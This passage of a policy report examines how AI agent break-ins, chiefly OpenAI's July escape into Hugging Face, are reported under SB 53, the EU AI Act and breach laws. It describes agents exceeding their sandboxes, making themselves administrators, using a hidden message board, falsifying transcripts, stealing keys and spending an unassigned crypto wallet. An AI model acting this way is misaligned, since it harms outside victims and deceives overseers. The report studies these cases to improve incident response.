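The public databases of AI incidents were later still. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* has an identifier dated 1 September, 33 days after Anthropic published its account and at least four months after the earliest break-in. The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news stories, and this one concerns the changes Anthropic made afterwards, so an earlier entry may exist. The entry was written by AI and wrongly classifies the system's task as detecting events and anomalies, although the models were breaking into companies. Researchers can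 use such a database to count publicised incidents, but victims would find an attack listed there only after it had been in the news.

### What official warnings achieve

National agencies also warn individual organisations, and their results give some idea of what a CSIRT could do for victims of AI agents. CISA says it sent more than 1,200 notices in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024 to organisations that criminals seemed to be preparing to attack with ransomware. Researchers and technology companies supply the tips, and CISA's regional staff contact the victim, ideally before the criminals encrypt anything.

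CISA has published clearer results for a related programme that warns organisations about vulnerable equipment. It sent 1,754 warnings in 2023, and recipients patched, protected or disconnected the equipment in 852 cases, or 49%. CISA had no unwarned group for comparison, so it isn't clear how many would have acted anyway. In the notification experiments, between 2% and 45% of those who weren't warned still acted.

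Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sent 542 tailored warnings in the year to August 2024, up from 258 the year before. Nearly half concerned signs of a coming ransomware attack. The centre also runs Early Warning, a free automated service that alerts organisations when their registered internet addresses or domains appear in its feeds of malicious activity.

Those alerts cover attacks from the organisation's own addresses as well as attacks on it. A British laboratory or evaluator that registered its test machines' addresses could therefore learn from the NCSC that its agents were attacking someone. Registering costs almost nothing, but it helps only if the victim's complaint or some other detection gets into the feeds and the agent connects directly. AISI's agent used Tor and another proxy, so any alert would probably have gone to their operators.

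### Exercises

CISA tested its ideas for the playbook in two tabletop exercises in 2024 and used what it learned to write it. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency without touching real systems. More than 50 specialists from government and industry took part in June, and about 150 in September, when the scenario was an AI security incident in the financial sector. As CISA described them, the exercises dealt with threats to organisations' AI systems, which may partly explain why the playbook is so awkward to apply to a laboratory whose own agent is the intruder.

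In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An hour is enough to find out whether participants know who is allowed to switch the system off, but not to test whether night-shift staff would find the right transcript.

CNAS wanted regular exercises with government, companies and nonprofits so that incident responders get to know one another. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA told developers to run drills that include detection and reporting, and to set up channels for affected outsiders to contact them.

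The July incident would make a good drill. Organisers could give one team Hugging Face's notice and another team OpenAI's record of the damaged package store, and time how long they take to connect the two. They could then repeat the drill with the server's name in the notice. The difference between the two times would be a direct estimate of how much time sharing indicators saves, at least for teams that know they are in a drill.

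### Would the proposals have shortened the July gap?

Coordination could have shortened the time between Hugging Face's discovery of the break-in and the end of OpenAI's tests late on 19 July, though it could not have helped Hugging Face notice the break-in. If OpenAI had learned on 16 July, the day of the public notice, that its tests were responsible, it could have stopped them about three days earlier. If Hugging Face recognised the attack on 13 July and could have reached OpenAI that day, the tests could have ended about six days earlier than they did. In both cases, OpenAI would have avoided the second intrusion into its own systems.

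The simplest proposal is a staffed hotline between laboratories. Staffing it around the clock takes at least five employees, since a week has 168 hours, but large developers can easily afford that. A hotline limited to laboratories would have excluded Hugging Face, which had the evidence. Even a line open to victims might have failed, because the two companies talked on 17 July and learned nothing. The person answering would have needed a routine question to ask, such as whether the caller had found hostnames or account names the laboratory could search for.

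Sharing indicators would have worked much better, because Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's own server. But its notice did not link the attack to a laboratory, so Hugging Face would probably have sent the name to one only if it routinely shared indicators from every agent attack, which nobody did in July.

Some proposals would have testers register hacking tests in advance with a neutral party, such as a CSIRT, giving the dates, the addresses the test uses and an emergency number. A victim could then ask whether a test was under way. In July, the addresses would not have helped, because OpenAI did not expect its agents to reach the internet and much of the attack came through the Modal customer's application. But the neutral party could have used the emergency numbers to phone everyone with a test registered for that week once it saw a notice about an autonomous hacking agent.

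Advance notice would have been more useful in AISI's case, where AISI deliberately gave the agent internet access. GitHub, which had suspended the agent's account, or Demir, who had publicly accused it of planting malware, could have asked the neutral party about the agent. The register would not have covered the RubyGems and Medicare cases, since OpenAI described the agents' tasks at RubyGems as benign and the agent in the Medicare portal was doing research.

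*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes standard contents for reports on agent incidents. Developers would keep and share activity logs, details of how the system was built and information about the tools it could use. This would mainly help investigators explain an incident afterwards. It would have sped things up in July only if both companies had filed reports with the same body and included the server's name.

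OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after agents had taken over the package store, and it would have known the server's name. If it had reported this as a control incident, the report could have been matched with Hugging Face's as soon as Hugging Face filed one. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes to CISA's form in November that should make such links easier to see. But OpenAI treated the events of 5 July more as a broken server than as misbehaviour by its agents, and a voluntary form would not have changed that.

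*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter system, in which a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. The case would be a set of claims about why the release is acceptable, and any event that weakened one of them would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment.

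When the agency would have learned of the July incident depends on which event starts the reporting period. If the period began with the takeover of the package store, the agency would have known by the evening of 6 July, more than four days before the first leak from Hugging Face. If it began when OpenAI discovered the link on 20 July, the deadline would have fallen on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public anyway. The model that did most of the damage was also unreleased, so OpenAI might not yet have written any claims about it that the event could weaken.

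On 4 August, OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories "in the coming weeks" to improve shared practices for risky tests. It also planned to review its arrangements for third-party tests, including how testers notify it of incidents. Better notification might have shortened the six days that AISI took to tell OpenAI about its agents, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running that test itself.

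Members of Congress have proposed federal boards to investigate incidents afterwards. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey, and the bipartisan November bill would also create a board. If a board could question staff, it might find out why OpenAI's on-call responders let the June run continue, which OpenAI has not explained.

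The May attack on RubyGems makes a stronger case for coordination than the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the RubyGems attack was not publicly attributed for four months. If a CSIRT had sent a few of the package names containing "oai" to the large AI developers in May, it might have got an answer within days, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI would still have had to act on that information.

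Agent incidents also cross borders. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, considers far more serious incidents, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. CNAS recommends working out real-time responses with international partners, including adversaries. CSIRTs are a plausible place to start, because they already exchange routine reports with each other even when their governments are on bad terms.

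### Secrecy

Laboratories don't want to reveal unreleased models, test methods or the layout of their networks. Victims worry about their reputation, and police may ask them to keep quiet to avoid alerting a suspect.

To match two incidents, a neutral party needs only a hostname, an account name or a few lines of the agent's text, along with someone to call. It doesn't need to know which model was involved or how well the model did on the test.

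The parties can compare hostnames without disclosing them by using a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length and always gives the same code for the same text. Hugging Face could have circulated the code for the server's name, and each laboratory could have compared it with the codes for its own servers. Because changing one character changes the whole code, the method works only for exact names and can't match descriptions of behaviour. An outsider can also hash likely names until one matches, and so learn the hostname.

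Voluntary sharing does little when a laboratory wants to keep an incident secret. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies' ten practices include coordination with affected parties, but all ten are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them for organisations that train and test agents, not for the organisations those agents attack.

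### Antitrust

Rival companies may worry that exchanging information will breach competition law, especially when a few of them dominate a market. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law added explicit protection, though Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025.

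Sharing a malicious hostname is easy to defend, since it reveals nothing about prices or products. A register of upcoming tests is harder to defend, because rivals may infer from a burst of hacking tests that a new model is nearly ready. An agreement among laboratories to suspend testing together would raise harder questions. Much of the difficulty with the register would disappear if a CSIRT received the schedules and showed them to no competitor. When a victim called, the CSIRT would need to disclose only a phone number.

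### Overload

Security teams were already struggling in late 2026. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) cites incident response firms that had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. CISA was dealing with criminals' use of AI hacking tools such as Artex, and the FBI had itself been breached. A report that waits in a queue for a day would be too late for the attacks Canadian officials described, in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it.

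The number of laboratory incidents is probably small by comparison. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer. A thousand between June and August would be about 11 a day for the whole industry. A small team could handle that, unless developers also sent in every false alarm from their monitors.

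The definition of an incident therefore matters. Apollo Research, a group that studies AI risks, describes little room between a definition that misses threats and one that raises unnecessary alarms. It adds that a complicated definition wastes time because staff have to work out whether an event qualifies. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for tying reporting requirements to public purposes. If the purpose is to find out whose agent is attacking someone, a hostname, a time and a phone number are enough, and a computer can check them against other reports before anyone reads them. Explaining why the agent did it takes far more detail, which can wait until the attack is over.

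The FBI also wants reports to reach the right people faster. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes the FBI's director as saying that "streamlined" reporting is an aim of Countershift, a six-step programme the agency promoted on 1 December.

Small developers may find even a short form and an emergency line burdensome. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that many companies and trade groups told NIST they wanted shared infrastructure, and that trade associations wanted voluntary guidance. An association representing app makers warned that rules designed for the largest companies could shut small developers out. A shared emergency line would partly address that concern, because a company with ten employees can't have someone on call every night.

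## Legal texts: who must report an agent incident, to whom and how fast

Within about a day and a half of its own alert, OpenAI told Hugging Face that their investigations were likely linked. It probably had no legal duty to do so. The laws that apply to AI developers mostly require reports to a government, while those on ordinary break-ins mostly require the victim to report. A developer whose agent has broken into someone else's server can therefore comply with nearly all of these laws without contacting the server's owner.

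Each law sets out who must report, which events they must report, to whom and by when. The definition of a reportable event is the hardest part to apply to AI agents, because legislators usually wrote it with deaths, stolen personal data or failing power grids in mind.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", set out in the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

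1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

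A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things. Two of them, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, fit the July break-in well.

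Nobody was hurt in July, which rules out the first and third categories. The losses were too small for the second. SB 53 counts intangible property, so stolen source code could add to the total, but no published account puts the losses anywhere near $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the fourth category applies. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board, made themselves administrators and falsified parts of some transcripts. But OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. It could also argue that nothing the agents did made a disaster on that scale more likely.

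The state agrees with OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He may have been right, but the most relevant evidence on the fourth category, in OpenAI's technical report and METR's findings about falsified transcripts, came out later that month.

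KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as another reason that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the fourth category, and only to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to make models attack an assigned target.

The definition depends on how much computing power was used to train a model, so it can cover one that the developer hasn't released. The report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A model still in training may not meet the definition until it passes 10^26 operations, and outsiders can't easily check this because developers rarely publish how many operations they have used.

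The developer must also report incidents that happen while someone else is testing its model. Contractors such as Irregular have no reporting duty of their own unless they train models of that size.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes the first deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April and Anthropic found it in July. If the incident had qualified, the deadline under the enacted law would have been 8 August, while a deadline counted from the break-in would have passed before anyone looked.

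The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but not to victims. Victims also can't obtain the reports through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with the details anonymised and combined.

Members of the public can also send reports to the office, but it is required to review only those from developers. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a way to contact them when releasing a new model. A victim could use it, but the law doesn't require the developer to answer at night or to pass messages to the staff who run tests.

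### New York's RAISE Act

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

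The shorter deadline would not have helped in a case like July's, because the reporting trigger is probably just as hard to meet. The amendments aligned several key definitions with California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that both states define catastrophic risk the same way. Reports must also contain the same information as in California. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that victims cannot sue under the act.

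New York has an easier way to add a duty to warn victims. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* quotes a clause that lets the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department could try to use it to require such warnings by regulation. A developer might argue that the clause covers only reports to the state and the public.

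### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

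The act gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, does:

| What the model led to | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or stolen model weights | 5 days |
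| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, so it must meet the act's general duty but not the fixed deadlines.

The five-day category fits the July break-in better than anything in SB 53 because it requires no injury. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were probably involved, so its first report would have been due on 25 July.

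The act may well not have applied, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. But OpenAI's announcement, quoted by KQED, also named GPT-5.6 Sol and distinguished it from the "pre-release" model. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have struggled to rely on the exemption for Sol's part in the attack.

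The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to get out.

The duty to report existed in July, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring it. The EU gained powers in August to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers, according to a news article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. It isn't clear which rule, if any, OpenAI was following when it sent the incident report that the Commission confirmed receiving in September.

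### Laws written for ordinary break-ins

More general laws on cybersecurity and personal data apply whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent:

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | First deadline and recipient | Who else must hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU; the UK has a similar law) | The organisation in charge of the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware; data protection authority | The people concerned, if the risk to them is high |
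| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours; national CSIRT or regulator | Customers, where appropriate |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | A malicious actor exploits a flaw in the product | 24 hours; CSIRT and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Affected users |
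| California's data breach law | Businesses that own the data | Somebody acquires certain unencrypted personal data without permission | 30 days; the residents concerned | The attorney general, if there are more than 500 residents |
| US stock-exchange disclosure | Companies with listed shares | A material cybersecurity incident on the company's own systems | Four business days after judging it material; the public | Nobody |
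| CIRCIA (US), as drafted in 2024 | Critical infrastructure organisations | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; CISA | Nobody |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience legislation | Essential services, data centres and IT service companies, among others | A significant incident | 24 hours; regulator and the NCSC | Customers likely to suffer harm |

Some of these were not binding during the July attack. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its duties depend on a final rule from CISA. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. It still appears to rely on the voluntary form it revised in November. The UK government introduced its legislation in November 2025, and the new duties need further regulations before they take effect.

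In almost every row, the duty to report falls on the organisation whose systems or data were breached. The Cyber Resilience Act instead places it on the maker of the faulty product. No row requires a report from the party responsible for the intruder, which is understandable because a criminal would be unlikely to comply. An AI laboratory whose agent is the intruder differs in that it has a compliance department that could file a report.

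These laws can apply to a developer that is the victim of its own agents. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems on 19 July. If they had reached personal data covered by the GDPR, OpenAI would have had to consider reporting the incident, as it would after an attack by criminals.

### What Hugging Face had to report

Hugging Face recognised the intrusion between 13 and 16 July. If the agents had access to personal data and this put people at risk, its 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach under the GDPR fell between 16 and 19 July. Weekends count towards the 72 hours. Unauthorised access alone can be a breach, so Hugging Face did not have to establish that anyone had copied the data. When OpenAI announced its role, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken customer or partner data.

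NIS2 is harder to apply. Hugging Face rents out computing power for running AI models, so it probably counts as a cloud service, and administrator-level access to several clusters could have caused severe disruption. An early warning to the authorities would then have been due between 14 and 17 July. But NIS2 is a directive that each country has to write into its own law, and France, where Hugging Face has an office, missed the deadline.

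Whether California's law applies depends more on what the agents acquired. Its list of personal data includes a user name with a password that opens an online account. An access token, which a program uses in place of a password, fits the list less clearly. If the law applied, the affected residents should have received notice by mid-August.

Hugging Face and OpenAI were both private companies in July, so the stock-market rule on disclosing incidents did not apply to them. Meta, whose model broke into a third party's system, is publicly traded, but the rule covers incidents on a company's own systems. Meta would have had to disclose the break-in only if it was important enough to investors to fall under more general disclosure rules.

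Hugging Face may have had a duty to warn OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack. Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and wrote on 17 July to ask whether its data was affected. If Hugging Face had been storing personal data for OpenAI and the agents had reached that data, Hugging Face would have had to notify OpenAI. OpenAI had no matching duty to notify Hugging Face.

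Duties that fall on victims also fail when the victim doesn't know about the attack. The 72 hours start only when the organisation becomes aware, so the two companies Anthropic reached in July could not have been late, even though the earliest break-in dated from April. If such a company holds customers' data, it cannot warn those customers until the developer tells it about the break-in. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out in its alert on the Anthropic cases that the party that caused a breach may hold the records needed to decide whether one occurred, and may not look at them until something outside prompts it to. The alert wrongly says that the affected companies failed to notice in both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, when Hugging Face did notice.

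### When the clock would have started

Deadlines usually run from discovery, and OpenAI discovered the problem in stages. Suppose that a law had clearly covered the July incident. The table gives the last day for a report, depending on which event counted as discovery:

| Event that starts the clock | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert about a port sweep, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
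| OpenAI opens a security incident over its package store, 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| Alert about agents in OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| The companies match their evidence, 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Hugging Face's secrets first leaked on 11 July. Only the 72-hour and five-day deadlines counted from the first two events fall before that date. If the deadline is counted from 19 or 20 July, the attack had already ended by then, so it made no difference to the attack whether the deadline was three days or 15.

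The definition of an incident therefore matters more than the number of days allowed for reporting it. A report would have been due by 8 July only if the law covered agents that take over their own developer's server before they have harmed anyone outside the company. SB 53's fourth category comes closest, but it requires deception and an increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI staff, who treated the events of 5 July mainly as a server fault, might also have sincerely concluded that they had nothing to report.

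An early report could not have named Hugging Face as the target, because the attack had not yet happened. It would have helped only if the government had persuaded OpenAI not to restart its hacking tests. OpenAI restarted them on 7 July, a day before the 72-hour reporting deadline.

### Duties that do reach a victim

Some rules require one organisation to warn another, but nearly all of them depend on an existing relationship. The GDPR has such a rule for companies that handle a customer's data, and NIS2 and the UK legislation provide for warnings to a company's own customers. California requires a business that holds personal data for somebody else to tell the owner immediately after a breach. A lawyer might try to extend California's rule to a laboratory whose transcripts contain a stranger's stolen data, though the laboratory could reply that the breach happened on the stranger's system,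 not its own.

The Cyber Resilience Act now requires JFrog to warn affected users when it learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, the program through which OpenAI's agents escaped. Such a warning could protect other companies that run the software. But an AI model trying to pass a test may not count as a "malicious actor", since the legislators presumably had people in mind.

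Developers can also create a duty for themselves. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they respond to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to warn affected organisations, California's attorney general could seek penalties if the developer broke that promise. The promise would be enforceable only within SB 53's narrow subject matter, and the developer would choose the wording.

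Contracts are more flexible. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, testing firms and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that spread from a supplier's systems to their own. This doesn't help a company that has no contract with the laboratory, but many of the most likely targets are platforms that the laboratories already use. GitHub's or Hugging Face's terms of use could require any customer that runs AI agents to report misuse of the platform within a day of discovering it.

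This pattern can arise even without a clear legal duty, as it did at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day of its alarm, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. OpenAI, whose model was also involved, heard six days later. The institute would already have known how to reach another government body, but it had to work out which outsiders its agents had dealt with before it could contact them.

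### Proposals since July

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposal would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

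The proposal would fix SB 53's biggest gap, because an incident would not have to cause injury or a billion dollars of damage to be reportable. The July break-in and the worst of Anthropic's cases would clearly qualify. The thousands of edits on DseWiki probably would not, since the agents posted on pages that anyone could change. The Next Web's account of the proposal includes no requirement that the developer tell the third party.

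California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request. The laws highlighted in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) include a system of independent AI audits but apparently do not change SB 53's reporting trigger. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up oversight and pursue independent safety audits. The order also advances a proposed emergency shutdown mechanism, according to *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026). Five days later the state named the experts who would carry out the order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

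State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July incident. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It defined incidents more broadly and set a 72-hour deadline, so Wiener may well be right, but the reports would have gone to the state's attorney general.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July. The bill would require developers to report incidents and to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or slowdown after a "covered incident". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives two examples of such incidents: a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths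 or $100 million in damage.

These figures are lower than California's, and the break-in at Hugging Face might not have to reach them if it counts as a loss of control. Both articles describe government powers, but neither mentions warning victims. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, although the bill is sometimes presented as a response to the OpenAI incident. The timing may be why the bill focuses on stopping a dangerous model rather than helping the people it has attacked.

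The bill had not passed by 26 November. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wanted a vote before the new Congress takes over in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

Other federal proposals were no further along in September:

| Proposal | Content | Status in September 2026 |
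|---|---|---|
| Senator John Kennedy's bill | An AI kill switch | About to be introduced; no vote expected |
| Senator Josh Hawley's bill | AI safety | No vote expected |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal | A ban on superintelligence | No vote expected |
| One of 11 AI bills approved in House committees | Transparency, incident reports and outside audits | Had not reached the House floor |

The first three come from *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the last from *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterm elections.

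### Short deadlines or longer ones?

The best argument for a deadline of a day or less is that the victim may still be in danger. A stolen password works until somebody changes it. The victim's logs may also expire before it knows to save them. A developer can prevent this with little effort, because it already knows what its agent did and only has to pass on a time, an address and an account name.

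Developers that investigate serious incidents seem able to meet a deadline of about three days, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face and Anthropic did with the two organisations it could reach. A legal deadline would probably matter more in cases that developers treat as less serious, such as the edits on DseWiki.

Early reports are often wrong, though. Hugging Face's first notice, for example, was wrong about the intruder's model. Writing to several governments also takes staff away from stopping the agent, and a low reporting threshold would add to the authorities' backlog. A developer that warns a victim may give the victim evidence for a lawsuit, so the developer's lawyers will want time to check the wording.

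Staged reporting deals with most of these problems. NIS2 requires a brief warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A developer could likewise send the victim a first warning of three or four lines, marked as provisional, and explain the agent's behaviour later. If the developer can't find a working contact, as happened with one of the organisations in Anthropic's tests, it could ask the national CSIRT to pass the warning on.

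A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not help if the developer never looks for incidents, and a developer that searches less will have fewer incidents to report. Starting the deadline at the incident itself would remove the advantage of searching less, but it would also penalise developers for failing to report incidents they did not know about.

OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory would be a fairer remedy if regulators can check whether the monitoring works. At the August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A developer that has sent the state no reports may have had no reportable incidents, or may never have looked for any.

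## What developers owe victims and other responders: arguments, lawsuits and practice

On 26 June an OpenAI model under test came across a cryptocurrency wallet online, which the testers had not given it, and used it to make a payment that helped with its task. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the model considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have stolen them. OpenAI discovered the payment in September. A warning at that point might have helped the owner protect any remaining funds, but it would not have returned the money. OpenAI describes the wallet as a test wallet, so the loss may have been trivial.

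A developer can give a victim one kind of help and withhold another, so it is worth separating what it might owe:

| What the developer might owe | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| A prompt warning | Replace passwords, close the hole and save logs before they expire |
| Indicators and log extracts | Find out what else the agent reached |
| Help with cleanup | Repair systems sooner and with fewer staff |
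| Preserved evidence | Check the developer's account later, or use the evidence in court |
| Compensation | Recover the cost of investigation, repairs and lost business |
| Notice to secondary victims | Protect people whose data or keys the agent took from somebody else |
| A public account | Search their own records and avoid the same mistake |

Secondary victims are easy to overlook. According to OpenAI, its agents took dozens of outside companies' API keys from Hugging Face's servers on 12 July. An API key lets a program use another company's service, so each stolen key may have exposed an organisation that had nothing to do with the attack. Agents also copied rows from private datasets into a public one. The owners of that data needed a warning as much as Hugging Face did.

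### Why warn a victim when no law requires it?

One argument is that the developer created the danger. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, people who discover that their actions have put others at unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent it, even if they could not have foreseen it. Stolen data is not physical harm, so a court might not apply the rule to an AI developer. But the moral reasoning still applies, because a developer that set an agent running is more responsible for the result than a stranger who happens to find a leaked password.

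Some victims left their passwords in public, as a developer might point out. That may reduce the developer's share of the blame, but it makes a warning more useful, because an exposed password will also work for the next intruder.

The developer's lawyers will probably have a stronger objection, which is that a warning could become evidence against the company. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. OpenAI hired outside experts to assist its lawyers during the July response, perhaps partly to secure that protection. But the protection isn't guaranteed. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

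However, privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. A developer can tell a victim that an agent logged in to a certain account at a certain time without disclosing what its lawyers think about liability. Warning the victim will still make a lawsuit more likely, since a victim that knows nothing can't sue. A developer might keep quiet for that reason, but avoiding a lawsuit is a poor justification for silence.

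Another argument is that only the developer has the transcripts. A victim can learn from its own logs that somebody read a file, but not what the agent did with the contents or which other accounts it tried. The objection is that transcripts may reveal how an unreleased model reasons, how a test works or what the agent stole from other victims. Anthropic said it published only one transcript, from the PyPI case, to protect the affected organisations.

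This is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weak reason to refuse to help a victim privately. The victim needs the commands that touched its systems, the times, the source addresses and a list of what the agent took. The developer can extract these and leave out the model's reasoning. Secondary victims are harder to warn, because telling a company that its key leaked from Hugging Face reveals something about Hugging Face. The developer could ask the first victim to pass on the warning by a deadline, or tell the key's owner to replace it, without saying where the agent found it.

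The simplest argument for warning victims quickly is that others can use a stolen password until the victim changes it. For example, agents in separate tests used the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents had posted on their message board. The usual objection is that a false alarm wastes the recipient's time, may lead them to shut down a working service, and makes them less likely to take the next warning seriously.

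### Warn on suspicion, or after confirmation?

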